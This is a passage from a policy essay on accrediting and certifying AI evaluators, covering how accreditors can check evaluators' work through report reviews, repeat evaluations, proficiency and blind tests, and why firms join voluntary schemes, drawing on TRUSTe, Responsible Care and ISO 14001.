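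Even under GWO's scheme, an employer who looks up a technician learns that they passed, but little about whether one school teaches better than another. Much less is known about AI courses. Comparing pass rates on a common examination would help a little, but a course that admits only experienced data scientists would look excellent whatever it taught. It would be better to have students examine the same flawed system before and after each course, and to compare courses by how many more flaws their students find afterwards. Certification for inspectors who look for cracks in metal usually includes a similar practical test on samples with known defects.

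### A firm full of certified people

A bank could hire a firm whose ten evaluators all hold a respected certificate and find that nobody there knows how to attack its chatbot, because all ten took the governance track. Evaluators with a good mix of certificates still have to work together. Interviewees in *Going pro?* stressed that a lawyer and a data scientist need to be able to explain their findings to each other, a skill that an examination taken alone tests badly.

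The firm also makes decisions that no certificate covers. A manager may allow three days for a job that needs three weeks, remove a worrying paragraph from the report, or accept a consulting contract from the company under assessment. Certified staff would know that these decisions were wrong, and a code of ethics could give them a reason to refuse. The threat of losing a personal credential might make the refusal easier to explain to the manager, but someone who depends on the salary may keep quiet anyway.

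Certifying people does have one advantage over accrediting firms, because the credential follows the person. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's security incident came from two organisations, so no single firm's accreditation would have covered the team.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) propose a return to vouching for firms, at least where the stakes are highest. The AI Security Institute would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would then recognise the firms that meet them. They concede that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit. Recognising firms could work alongside certifying individuals, with UKAS checking a firm's independence and management and personal certificates serving as evidence of its staff's skills.

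### A certified evaluator without access

Suppose a developer hires a certified evaluator to test whether its recruitment tool is biased against older applicants, but refuses to give her the training data or any real applications. She knows what data she needs, but her certificate gives her no right to it. She can decline the job, test the tool on invented applicants and report what was missing, or write a clean report that doesn't mention the missing data. A code of ethics could make the last option grounds for losing the certificate. But it could not make the developer share the data or stop it from replacing her with someone who had never signed the code.

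Even a government body can be denied access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned only after 17 days. The institute employs some of the world's most skilled evaluators, and better qualifications would not have shortened the wait.

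The consortium's work on information could help the evaluator a little. The UK government lists what an evaluator might need, including documents about how a company manages its system, the training data and the model's internal parameters. Because companies worry about exposing trade secrets, it also suggests secure environments in which an evaluator can examine a system without taking anything away. If a published guide stated that a bias audit normally requires real applications, the developer would find its refusal harder to justify. But the guidance would be voluntary, and the government has promised only to explore ways of putting it into practice.

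A certificate also does not change who picks the evaluator. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes replacing auditors chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they assess risk. An insurer that would have to pay for the harm caused by a biased recruitment tool has a good reason to demand the job applications before it sets a price. A large customer could also refuse to buy the tool until the evaluator had seen them.

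## How an accrediting body checks an evaluator's work

The case for accreditation also assumes, as its second premise, that the coordinating body can tell which evaluators meet its standard. Otherwise even a good standard is of little use. The body can read an applicant's documents, visit its office, watch its staff work, review its old reports, repeat one of its evaluations or give it a test. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones usually cost more.

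### Documents, visits and watching staff at work

An assessor can check application documents with little effort, and can identify a firm that has no conflict-of-interest policy or has never tested the kind of system it claims to test. But, as with CREST's accreditations, the applicant chooses what the assessor reads, and a consultant could draft an excellent testing procedure that the firm's staff never read.

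On a site visit, the assessor chooses which work to examine. She might pick a finished chatbot evaluation and ask for the plan, the prompts, the model's raw responses and the name of the person who approved the report. If the firm cannot produce them, it probably doesn't follow its written procedures. A visit takes up several people's time on both sides, and a firm that knows the date can tidy up beforehand. The assessor also learns more about whether the firm follows its procedures than about whether those procedures find faults.

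In a witnessed assessment, like those UKAS carries out, the assessor might see an evaluator give up on an attack too early, or take the failure of a badly worded prompt as proof that the chatbot is safe. The assessor must know enough to notice such mistakes, and the client must let her observe. Witnessing suits AI testing less well than auditing, because software may run thousands of prompts overnight, and the important decisions, such as which prompts to try and when to stop, may be spread over weeks. People also tend to work more carefully when someone is watching.

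### Reviewing past reports

A reviewer gets a better picture of a firm's ordinary work by reading its old reports alongside the records behind them. The reviewer can find conclusions that the evidence does not support, tests that the firm ran but left out, and limitations it failed to mention. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that oversees IVOs to review some evaluations chosen at random, those with the most serious consequences, and those that have drawn credible complaints. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes something similar for the European Union, where a taskforce would approve outside evaluators, review their fitness periodically, and audit the methods and results of evaluations before and after a model's release.

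A small random sample of a firm's reports can easily miss the deficient ones. If a share *p* of the reports are deficient, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 10 per cent are deficient, a sample of five has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 29 reports. Five clean reports are weak evidence of quality, because even a firm with 45 per cent of its reports deficient would produce five clean ones about one time in twenty.

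These figures assume that the reviewer spots every deficiency. If she spots only half of them, reading five reports gives her a 23 per cent chance of finding one, and she would have to read 59 for a 95 per cent chance. The figures also assume that the firm has written a large number of reports. If a small evaluator had written 20 reports, two of them deficient, a sample of five would have a 45 per cent chance of including a deficient one, but the body would still have to read 16 of the 20 to be 95 per cent sure of catching one.

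Choosing reports that have drawn complaints makes the accrediting body more likely to find a deficient one. If 40 per cent of those reports were deficient, a sample of five would include at least one deficient report 92 per cent of the time. The body could not use that sample to estimate the usual quality of the firm's work, which is a reason to choose some reports at random.

A reviewer can also see only the tests the evaluator ran. If a bank's chatbot would reveal account details in response to a prompt the evaluator never tried, the records will not show that flaw.

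### Repeating an evaluation

A second team testing the same chatbot might type that prompt. Repeating an evaluation can therefore catch what a review misses, but it costs about as much as the original work. At AEF-1's minimum of 20 business days, repeating even one evaluation a year could be a heavy burden for a small evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for the repeat from a protected reserve within a fund that AI companies have to finance. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. Having someone regrade the model's saved responses would be cheaper, but it would catch errors in grading and not a failure to ask the right questions.

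A second team that rechecks an evaluation should not know what the first team concluded. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses the only study of second opinions in firearms examination, where examiners judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. The study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so it shows that knowing the first conclusion influenced second examiners, but not which examiner was right.

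Two competent evaluation teams could also get different results for good reasons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same scoring whenever they compare results, but accepts that prompts may have to vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A sensible rule for repeating such evaluations would be to give both teams the same scoring rules and let them choose their own prompts. Differences in results would then mostly reflect how well each team drew out the model's abilities, along with some luck.

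### Proficiency tests and the z-score

In a proficiency test, an organiser gives several evaluators the same item and compares their results. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisers' competence, impartiality and consistent operation. One item can serve many evaluators, so each test costs far less than a repeat evaluation. FAPAS, which sells proficiency tests and so has an interest in the claim, argues that compliance with the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 cannot by itself guarantee accurate results. It has a point, since a laboratory can follow every procedure and still get the wrong answer.

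Organisers commonly convert each result into a z-score:

z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The standard deviation is the spread the organiser expects or will tolerate among competent participants. A z-score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, a score 2 to 3 away from zero is a warning, and anything further out is a failure that the participant has to investigate.

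Suppose an organiser knows that a model succeeds on 50 per cent of a large pool of tasks, and each evaluator tests it on 100 tasks drawn at random. The standard error from chance alone is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. An evaluator that reports 62 per cent is 12 points too high, so its z-score is 12 / 5 = 2.4, which is a warning. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the same result would have a z-score of 4.8, a clear failure. About one in 20 competent evaluators will fall outside ±2 by chance, so the organiser should expect some false alarms.

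The 5 points account only for chance differences in which tasks an evaluator draws and how the model happens to respond. Competent evaluators should agree more closely if they all ran the same 100 tasks, including some the model always solved and others it never solved. They might agree less if they chose their own prompts. An organiser could set a fair figure by first giving the item to several teams whose skill it trusts.

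A high score may also be a sign of skill, since the evaluator that reported 62 per cent might have found better prompts than the organiser did. When the purpose is to find out how dangerous a model could be, a z-score of −2.4 should worry an accreditor more than +2.4, because an evaluator that underestimates a dangerous ability may falsely reassure people.

### The right answer when nobody knows the risk

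Nobody can build a model with a known probability of causing a catastrophe, but there are several ways to obtain an assigned value for a narrower quantity.

The simplest check is to plant faults. An organiser could build a bank chatbot with ten hidden weaknesses and require firms to find at least eight. If the weaknesses were independent and equally hard to find, a firm that finds 90 per cent of such faults on average would pass about 93 per cent of the time, and one that finds half would pass about 5 per cent. The main drawback is that organisers can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

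Another way is for the organiser to compare evaluators' results with a reference result. A highly skilled team could produce this by spending weeks measuring how often a model completes certain tasks. The method suits abilities that can be measured by counting successes, but the reference result holds only for the version of the model the team tested.

Organisers can also base the assigned values on the consensus of the participants. An American programme for laboratories that measure lead in dust and paint did this with results from 118 laboratories, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001). The organisers first replaced the most extreme 5 per cent of results at each end with less extreme ones. For one paint sample, this cut the standard deviation from 0.881 to 0.040. Without this step, a few extreme results would have made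 almost any answer look acceptable.

The majority answer can also be wrong. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 firearms test in which none of the four bullets came from the gun being examined. "Inconclusive" was the most common answer for three of them, so the organiser counted it as correct. They also note that consensus scoring can in theory penalise an unusually skilled examiner who sees what the others miss. In AI evaluation, that could be the person with the best prompts.

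An organiser could also test judgement by giving several evaluators the same file of evidence with a crucial part removed. The organiser would know that the correct conclusion is "insufficient evidence". Kalkar and colleagues want proficiency tests to cover the ability to recognise when evidence is insufficient, alongside designing evaluations, applying methods and interpreting results.

All of these tests check how well an evaluator applies a method, not whether the method measures the danger, so a proficiency test can support the second premise but not the first.

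### Announced and blind tests

Participants in proficiency tests generally know they are being tested (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006, *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories*). They can therefore give the sample to their best analyst and check the answer twice. In a blind test, the organiser disguises the sample as ordinary work.

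EPA compared announced tests with blind ones. Over three rounds, twelve clients of accredited laboratories hid test samples among the dust and paint samples they normally sent. The test samples came from the same batches of material as a recent announced test, in which all the laboratories had reported acceptable results. In the blind test, 29 results (about 11 per cent) fell outside the limits from the announced test. The dust results were also more than twice as scattered as in the announced test, even after EPA excluded extreme values. The study was small, and each laboratory had analysed only one sample of each type in the announced test, so luck may explain part of the difference.

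A larger study of blood tests found a similar gap. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, sent blood from up to 72 pools to as many as 42 certified clinical laboratories, both openly and disguised as patients' specimens. They judged 17.7 per cent of the results from disguised samples unacceptable, against 4.5 per cent from open ones. They estimated that about 60 per cent of laboratories made special efforts on the open samples, but thought most of the differences were clinically insignificant.

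The gap could be wider in AI evaluation, because evaluators have more room for special effort. There is a limit to how carefully an analyst can measure a blood sample, but a firm that knows it is being tested could give its best people three weeks for a job that would normally get three days.

Blind tests do not always turn up errors. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has run a blind testing programme since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that staff had completed 901 disguised test cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 of them. The laboratory set and marked these tests itself, and the study did not compare the results with announced tests of the same items, so it does not contradict the two lead studies.

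The Houston programme also shows how much test results depend on the way answers are marked. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no wrong identifications or eliminations in 51 disguised firearms cases. But 40.3 per cent of the comparisons with a definite right answer ended as "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepted as satisfactory. Some of these inconclusive answers were reasonable, because the laboratory had deliberately included poor-quality bullets. To stop AI evaluators from earning a clean record through inconclusive answers, an organiser should decide beforehand which items contain enough evidence for a firm conclusion.

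Announced tests can also be too easy. Error rates in commercial firearms tests are usually 1 per cent or less, and Scurich and Albright cite the head of a major provider, who admitted that he had faced commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In the 2023 test, however, about 19 per cent of the answers on the three difficult bullets were false matches, partly because some examiners assumed that at least one bullet had to match. An AI test would encourage the same kind of guess if every system had a fault, so some systems should have none.

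### What a blind test costs

In Houston, materials for most kinds of blind test cost little or nothing, because the police supplied old evidence and staff made the rest. The exception was toxicology, where the laboratory spent $28,901 on supplies for its disguised blood samples in 2018, compared with $1,765 for announced tests from outside suppliers. Hundl and colleagues think a blind testing programme needs at least two full-time staff.

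Much of the work of running these tests goes into disguising them as ordinary work. Houston's analysts spotted some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner thought that a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory offered a gift card to anyone who spotted a test, so that it could improve the next one. EPA had to reimburse clients for the cost of analysing its samples, and left soil out of the study because laboratories would have noticed the unusually small quantities.

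An AI test would need a cover story as well. The accreditor could build a chatbot with invented customers and a plausible history of complaints, and a real bank could hire the firm to test it. Besides building the chatbot, the accreditor would have to pay the firm's normal fee, though it could reuse the chatbot until firms learned that it was a test.

### Few clients, changing models and confidential records

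Disguising a test would be much harder with evaluators of frontier models. Their clients are a handful of AI companies whose staff they know, so an invented developer would be unlikely to fool them. A real developer could pass off a modified model as an ordinary one, but it would then be helping to grade its own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues recommend hiding tests in routine work only "where feasible", and it may rarely be feasible with these evaluators.

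Changes to models also make repeat evaluations difficult. If a developer replaces a model before the second team starts, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the evaluators or the new version. A standard could require evaluators to keep every prompt and response, and developers could agree to preserve the version tested. For proficiency tests, an organiser could give all participants identical copies of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Forensic organisers cannot do this. Scurich and Albright describe a laboratory that bought two kits for the 2023 test and found that the bullets in one allowed a definite answer while those in the other did not. Skill with an open model may not carry over to a closed one, however, and the organiser would have to keep the tasks private so that they did not end up in training data.

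Confidentiality affects even the review of old reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body receive the full report, including confidential material, while the public gets a structured summary. Evaluators would work under enforceable confidentiality agreements. A voluntary accreditor cannot force a developer to accept this. It could require its members to include a contract clause letting the accreditor inspect their work, but members might then lose business to evaluators who did not ask for one.

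The small number of evaluators is also a problem, especially as the private specialists often concentrate on different risks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). If three of them took the same test and reported 50, 50 and 62 per cent, their average, used as the consensus, would be 54 per cent. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest result would have a z-score of 1.6, and nobody would receive a warning. Measured against a known value of 50 per cent, the same result would have a z-score of 2.4, which would trigger a warning. So a field this small should use planted faults or reference results instead of consensus.

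Organisers could also include more participants by testing skills that most evaluators share, such as grading responses or finding effective prompts. Government institutes could take part, since they have some practice at comparing results. Adan and colleagues report that the institutes had published three joint exercises by November 2026. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of their fund for open grants to develop proficiency tests, and would keep grant decisions separate from decisions about which evaluators to recognise.

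For firms that test chatbots, an accreditor could check competence fairly well with planted faults and an occasional blind job. For specialists in frontier models, it would have to rely more on records and on the few repeat evaluations that developers allow. But if such a specialist finishes only six reports a year, the accreditor can avoid the sampling problem by reading all six.

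## Why evaluators join and comply without legal compulsion

Even a body that checks its members well will achieve little if good evaluators see no reason to apply. The third premise of the case for accreditation is that evaluators gain enough from the mark to join and to keep to the standard. The AI schemes are too new to show whether this is true, so most of the evidence comes from older voluntary schemes for websites, factories and chemical companies. Some of those schemes attracted many members, but not always the ones that deserved the mark.

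### What an evaluator can gain

The most obvious reason to join is to gain clients. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation introduces accredited firms to possible customers and charges no fees, so a single contract might justify the effort of applying. An accreditation mark may also persuade customers who come without an introduction. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites research on shopping sites which found that merchants with a seal could charge more without losing customers.

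A purchasing rule is a stronger incentive, because a supplier without the mark loses the sale. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that Ford has required its suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. A British plan for AI is much weaker. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* (2025) reports that the government wants to build a tool called AI Management Essentials into its procurement rules. Suppliers would use it to assess their own management of AI, so the plan would not by itself bring work to accredited testers.

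Insurers can also create demand for testing. In the 1890s American fire insurers helped fund the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, since they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. An insurer that covered a bank's chatbot could ask for a test by an accredited firm, though it might prefer to judge testers by their record instead of their accreditation.

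Evaluators benefit indirectly from the protection companies get in court. Connecticut lets a company use a verification to support its case, and the company must hire an approved evaluator to get one. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) suggests that membership of a voluntary programme can help a company argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. A careless member could make the same argument unless the court looked at what the company had done. Legal protection also may not attract many members. About 25 American states protected companies that disclosed violations found in their own audits, but Potoski and Prakash found that factories in those states were no more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification.

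Access would be the most valuable reward for evaluators of frontier models, but OpenAI's four assessors obtained it without an accreditation mark. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes agreements that let the federal office CAISI evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI can get such terms because it is a government office. If developers promised to give access to any evaluator accredited for a stated risk, SecureBio and METR would have a good reason to seek accreditation.

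Such a promise would also protect evaluators' independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

Reputation among peers is an incentive that costs a scheme almost nothing to offer. King and Lenox describe how the chemical industry's trade association brought chief executives together and relied on the embarrassment of those whose companies lagged behind. AI evaluators are few and often know each other, so a colleague's opinion probably matters to them, but they may also hesitate to criticise a friend.

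### When a mark separates good firms from poor ones

Suppose an accreditation mark brings a testing firm $100,000 a year in extra business. A good firm already has skilled staff and proper records, so meeting the standard costs it only $40,000. A poor firm would have to hire people and rebuild its methods, which would cost $150,000. The good firm would gain $60,000 by joining and the poor firm would lose $50,000, so only the good firm applies, and clients can infer its quality from the mark. Economists call this signalling, and it works when earning the mark costs less than it is worth for good firms and more than it is worth for poor ones.

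Now suppose the accreditor checks only paperwork. The low-quality firm can pay a consultant $60,000 to write its policies and still gain $40,000. Both firms then join, so the mark doesn't help clients tell them apart.

The accreditor could restore the difference by adding a proficiency test. With the ten planted faults described earlier, the good firm would pass about 93 per cent of the time and the poor one about 5 per cent. If each firm gets one free attempt, the poor firm would spend $60,000 for a 5 per cent chance of earning $100,000. It would apply only if its chance of passing exceeded 60 per cent.

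| What the accreditor checks | Good firm's expected gain | Poor firm's expected gain | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full standard | $60,000 | −$50,000 | The good firm |
| Paperwork only | $60,000 | $40,000 | Both |
| Paperwork and a planted-fault test | $53,000 | −$55,000 | The good firm |

The table assumes that the good firm's costs stay at $40,000 throughout.

Making accreditation more valuable does not make up for weak checks. If a government bought only from accredited firms and accreditation became worth $200,000 to a firm, a poor firm facing the full standard would find it worthwhile to spend $150,000 on becoming a good one. But if the accreditor checked only paperwork, the firm would spend $60,000 on paperwork instead, and even worse firms would start to apply. A government that wants to use accreditation in its purchasing should therefore examine the accreditor's checks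 first. Raising the application fee does not help much, because good and poor firms pay the same fee.

The mark's value also differs between evaluators. A firm that tests chatbots for banks has many potential clients who have never heard of it, so a mark could bring it a lot of business. A specialist such as METR deals with a handful of developers that already know its work. A specialist that gained only $10,000 a year from the mark would stay out even if it could easily meet the standard, so a client would be wrong to take the missing mark as a sign of poor work.

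### Voluntary schemes as clubs

The political scientists Potoski and Prakash treat voluntary schemes as clubs. They build on the economist James Buchanan's 1965 analysis of goods that members can share without using them up, but which outsiders cannot enjoy. In a voluntary scheme, the shared good is the reputation of the mark. One factory's use of the ISO 14001 name does not stop another from using it, but a factory without a certificate can't claim it. A company could make the same improvements alone, but it would get less credit for them because outsiders can rarely see what happens inside a plant.

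A club of this kind has to offer enough to attract members who will bear the costs, which for ISO 14001 initially ranged from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. It also has to stop members from benefiting from the club's reputation while neglecting its standard.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in all clubs between attracting members and upholding standards. Government clubs can ease this tension because they have more to offer members. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency gave members of its Performance Track programme a low priority for routine inspections. Coglianese and Nash point out that a private body has no power to grant this benefit. CREST and the AI Evaluator Forum are private bodies, so they cannot offer it.

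A club's value also depends on its size. Once every evaluator belongs, the mark no longer distinguishes any of them, although an evaluator without it might look suspicious. An AI scheme could reach that point quickly because the field is so small. Evaluators may also benefit without joining. Nash notes that companies can enjoy many of the collective benefits of a trade association from outside it. Similarly, if accreditation made the public trust AI evaluation more, unaccredited evaluators would share in that trust.

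*Green Clubs* uses a mathematical model to compare governments, industry and environmental groups as sponsors of such schemes. In the model, a government may prefer to leave sponsorship to industry if checks are perfect, the government cannot control the club's size, and the public benefit is small enough. The last condition fits badly with evaluations meant to prevent catastrophes, though it might suit a mark for chatbots that recommend films.

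Potoski and Prakash also tested whether joining the club changed members' behaviour. They studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under clean air laws, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certification by the end of 2001. They compared how long each facility was out of compliance in 2000 and 2001, adjusting for its record in 1995 and 1996, its size, its inspections and the factors that led facilities to join. They estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by about 25 days a year. The reported averages for certified and uncertified facilities differ by only about four days, so the larger figure depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

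The facilities most likely to join ISO 14001 had middling compliance records. A facility that was out of compliance about half the time had a predicted 1.8 per cent chance of joining, compared with about 1 per cent for one that always or never complied. Facilities that inspectors visited more often were also more likely to join, so pressure from a regulator seems to have helped the voluntary scheme. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the scheme would work as well if the law were weaker.

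They suggest two reasons why members complied better. Some violations come from ignorance, and a management system helps a company find and correct them. Others are deliberate, and an outside auditor makes these harder to hide. They had no direct evidence for this explanation, but it is plausible for AI evaluators as well. A checklist could remind an evaluator to record which model version it tested, and an auditor could notice if it left out an embarrassing result.

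### Web seals that attracted the wrong members

In the 2000s, websites could buy a seal to reassure visitors that they respected privacy. The best-known seals came from TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal deserved less trust than sites without a seal.

Edelman used ratings by SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites and looked for harmful behaviour. The software entered a new email address into each site's forms and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned them for spyware. Edelman was on the company's advisory board, which gave him an interest in its ratings, but the method is sensible.

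Among about half a million popular sites, 924 had TRUSTe's seal. Of those, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. The difference remained after controlling for popularity and type of site, and when the comparison included only sites that offered downloads or had email forms.

Edelman also showed that a certificate should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. His figures imply that 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. A rational visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

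BBBOnLine did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 it certified, compared with about seven expected in a random group of that size. The difference was not statistically significant, so luck may explain it. The two organisations charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine. But TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to join a local Better Business Bureau. BBBOnLine's scrutiny was slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

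TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims are true, TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could correct its privacy policy, earn the seal and go on flooding its users with messages. TRUSTe could fairly object that Edelman judged its members on things it had never checked, but visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour.

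Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to learn that the seal was a poor guide, or never learned, which would help explain why sites kept paying for it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and less reputable ones that joined later could profit from the reputation the first members had built. By the measure he later used, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The first firms to join a new AI scheme may likewise be better than those that follow, so a good first year would be weak evidence that the scheme's checks work.

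### Responsible Care and its critics

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme provides stronger evidence of how members behave after joining, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions. The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, set up the programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s.

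Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress every year. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies.

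Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but neither of two statistical models showed a benefit from membership. In one, members improved more slowly than other companies. In the other, which compared each facility with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

These results do not prove that dirty companies joined to hide behind the programme. The trade association required its members to take part in Responsible Care, and many companies had joined the association before the programme began. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join later. They acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully. The evidence that the wrong companies joined is weaker than for TRUSTe, but the evidence that joining changed little is fairly strong.

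Later research made that evidence stronger. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that King and Lenox's first model ignored why companies chose to join, and that the second relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable production data. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and, for each plant, used the circumstances of the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

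They found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to those plants, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's average annual decline of 6 per cent.

Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, responded to early criticism by saying in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that its managers were taking Lenox's research seriously. From 2005 the programme required certification by an outside body, which should have made it harder to join without doing the work.

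The available studies of third-party certification found no clear improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small benefit.

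One possible explanation is that the standard required too little. According to Quality Digest, 87 per cent of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond the law at the start, but only 25 per cent did by 2002. A company that already obeyed the law could then have met most of the requirements without changing anything. For AI evaluators, this suggests that outside checks of members' compliance may not be enough, and that a standard needs to require more than competent firms already do.

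### What the British government learned from other sectors

The British government studied what makes certification effective before it chose to start with individual professionals. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) drew on fields such as aviation, healthcare, cybersecurity and sustainability labels. It concluded that certification depends partly on conditions outside any one scheme, including agreed principles and standards, a broad community of people who understand assurance, and sensible handling of change.

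An accreditation scheme must balance robustness against flexibility as conditions change. To resist a race to the bottom, it has to deal with complaints and remove poor certifiers, but it also has to revise its methods and let in new firms with better ideas. The unit therefore warned against accreditation requirements so strict that they stifle competition. This is good advice for a field with few evaluators, although TRUSTe's experience suggests that lax requirements are at least as dangerous.

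The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found that effective certification schemes are transparent, adaptable and able to work across borders. They also listen to a wide range of people, including those whom the certified product affects, and keep monitoring their own measurements. The unit warned that a scheme can fail if users do not recognise its mark, as some sustainability labels have. An AI accreditor therefore has to persuade not only testers to earn its mark but also banks and hospitals to ask for it.

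Its most useful point about incentives is that they work differently on different firms. Some firms seek certification to act on their values or distinguish their brand. Moderately engaged firms respond better to appeals to self-interest, such as the prospect of new business or the chance to show how they perform against a benchmark. Reluctant firms may need rules imposed on them. This fits Potoski and Prakash's finding that facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. The lessons are a qualitative summary and do not establish how much each incentive matters.

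### Legal duties and testing for show

There is a good case for keeping accreditation voluntary. A voluntary body can revise its standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, and good practice can spread before it becomes compulsory. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company waived its patent rights. Computer Weekly recounts that Britain required carmakers to fit seat belts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983.

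The Center for Democracy and Technology makes another argument in its 2026 guidelines for policymakers. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a co-author, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations which undergo an assessment only to meet a legal requirement are more likely to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. This seems right, because evaluators depend on employees to volunteer information, such as strange behaviour an engineer has noticed in a model. A law can't compel that as easily as it can make a developer hand over test records.

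Bauer-Kahan worries that a company may volunteer for tests to reassure the public, with no real wish to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. According to Computer Weekly, practitioners interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that companies lack sufficient reason to adopt assurance without regulation, especially without rules on who pays for harm. One thought that requiring audits widely would be the most direct way to build the profession.

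Responsible Care supports Bauer-Kahan's view. No law made the chemical companies join, yet they seem to have done little more than other companies. Firms can do the minimum under a voluntary code as easily as under a statute. But her reply does not answer O'Shaughnessy's point about cooperation, which matters most when a developer wants to know what is wrong with its model. A legal duty might add paperwork for that developer and make its staff more guarded. However, voluntary testing also lets a developer that would rather not know choose a friendly evaluator or none at all.

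Much therefore depends on how many developers are of each kind, which nobody can measure well from outside. But lawmakers can treat developers and evaluators differently. Illinois, for example, requires audits of large frontier developers but leaves accreditation voluntary for their auditors. If regulators and courts there treated a demanding accreditation as the best proof of competence, strict evaluators would have a strong reason to earn it.

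## Whether an accrediting body will discipline its own members

The fourth premise of the case for accreditation is that the coordinating body will withdraw the mark from members that fail. Doing so is awkward for the body because the failing member is usually a paying customer and may vote on how the body is run.

### Penalties without legal power

A private accreditor cannot fine a firm that never agreed to fines, and it cannot stop anyone from selling evaluations. But it controls its mark, and that gives it several penalties:

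- correction, where the member has to redo a test, rewrite a report or retrain staff by a set date;
- a narrower scope, so that a firm might keep its accreditation for data-leak tests but lose it for tests of financial advice;
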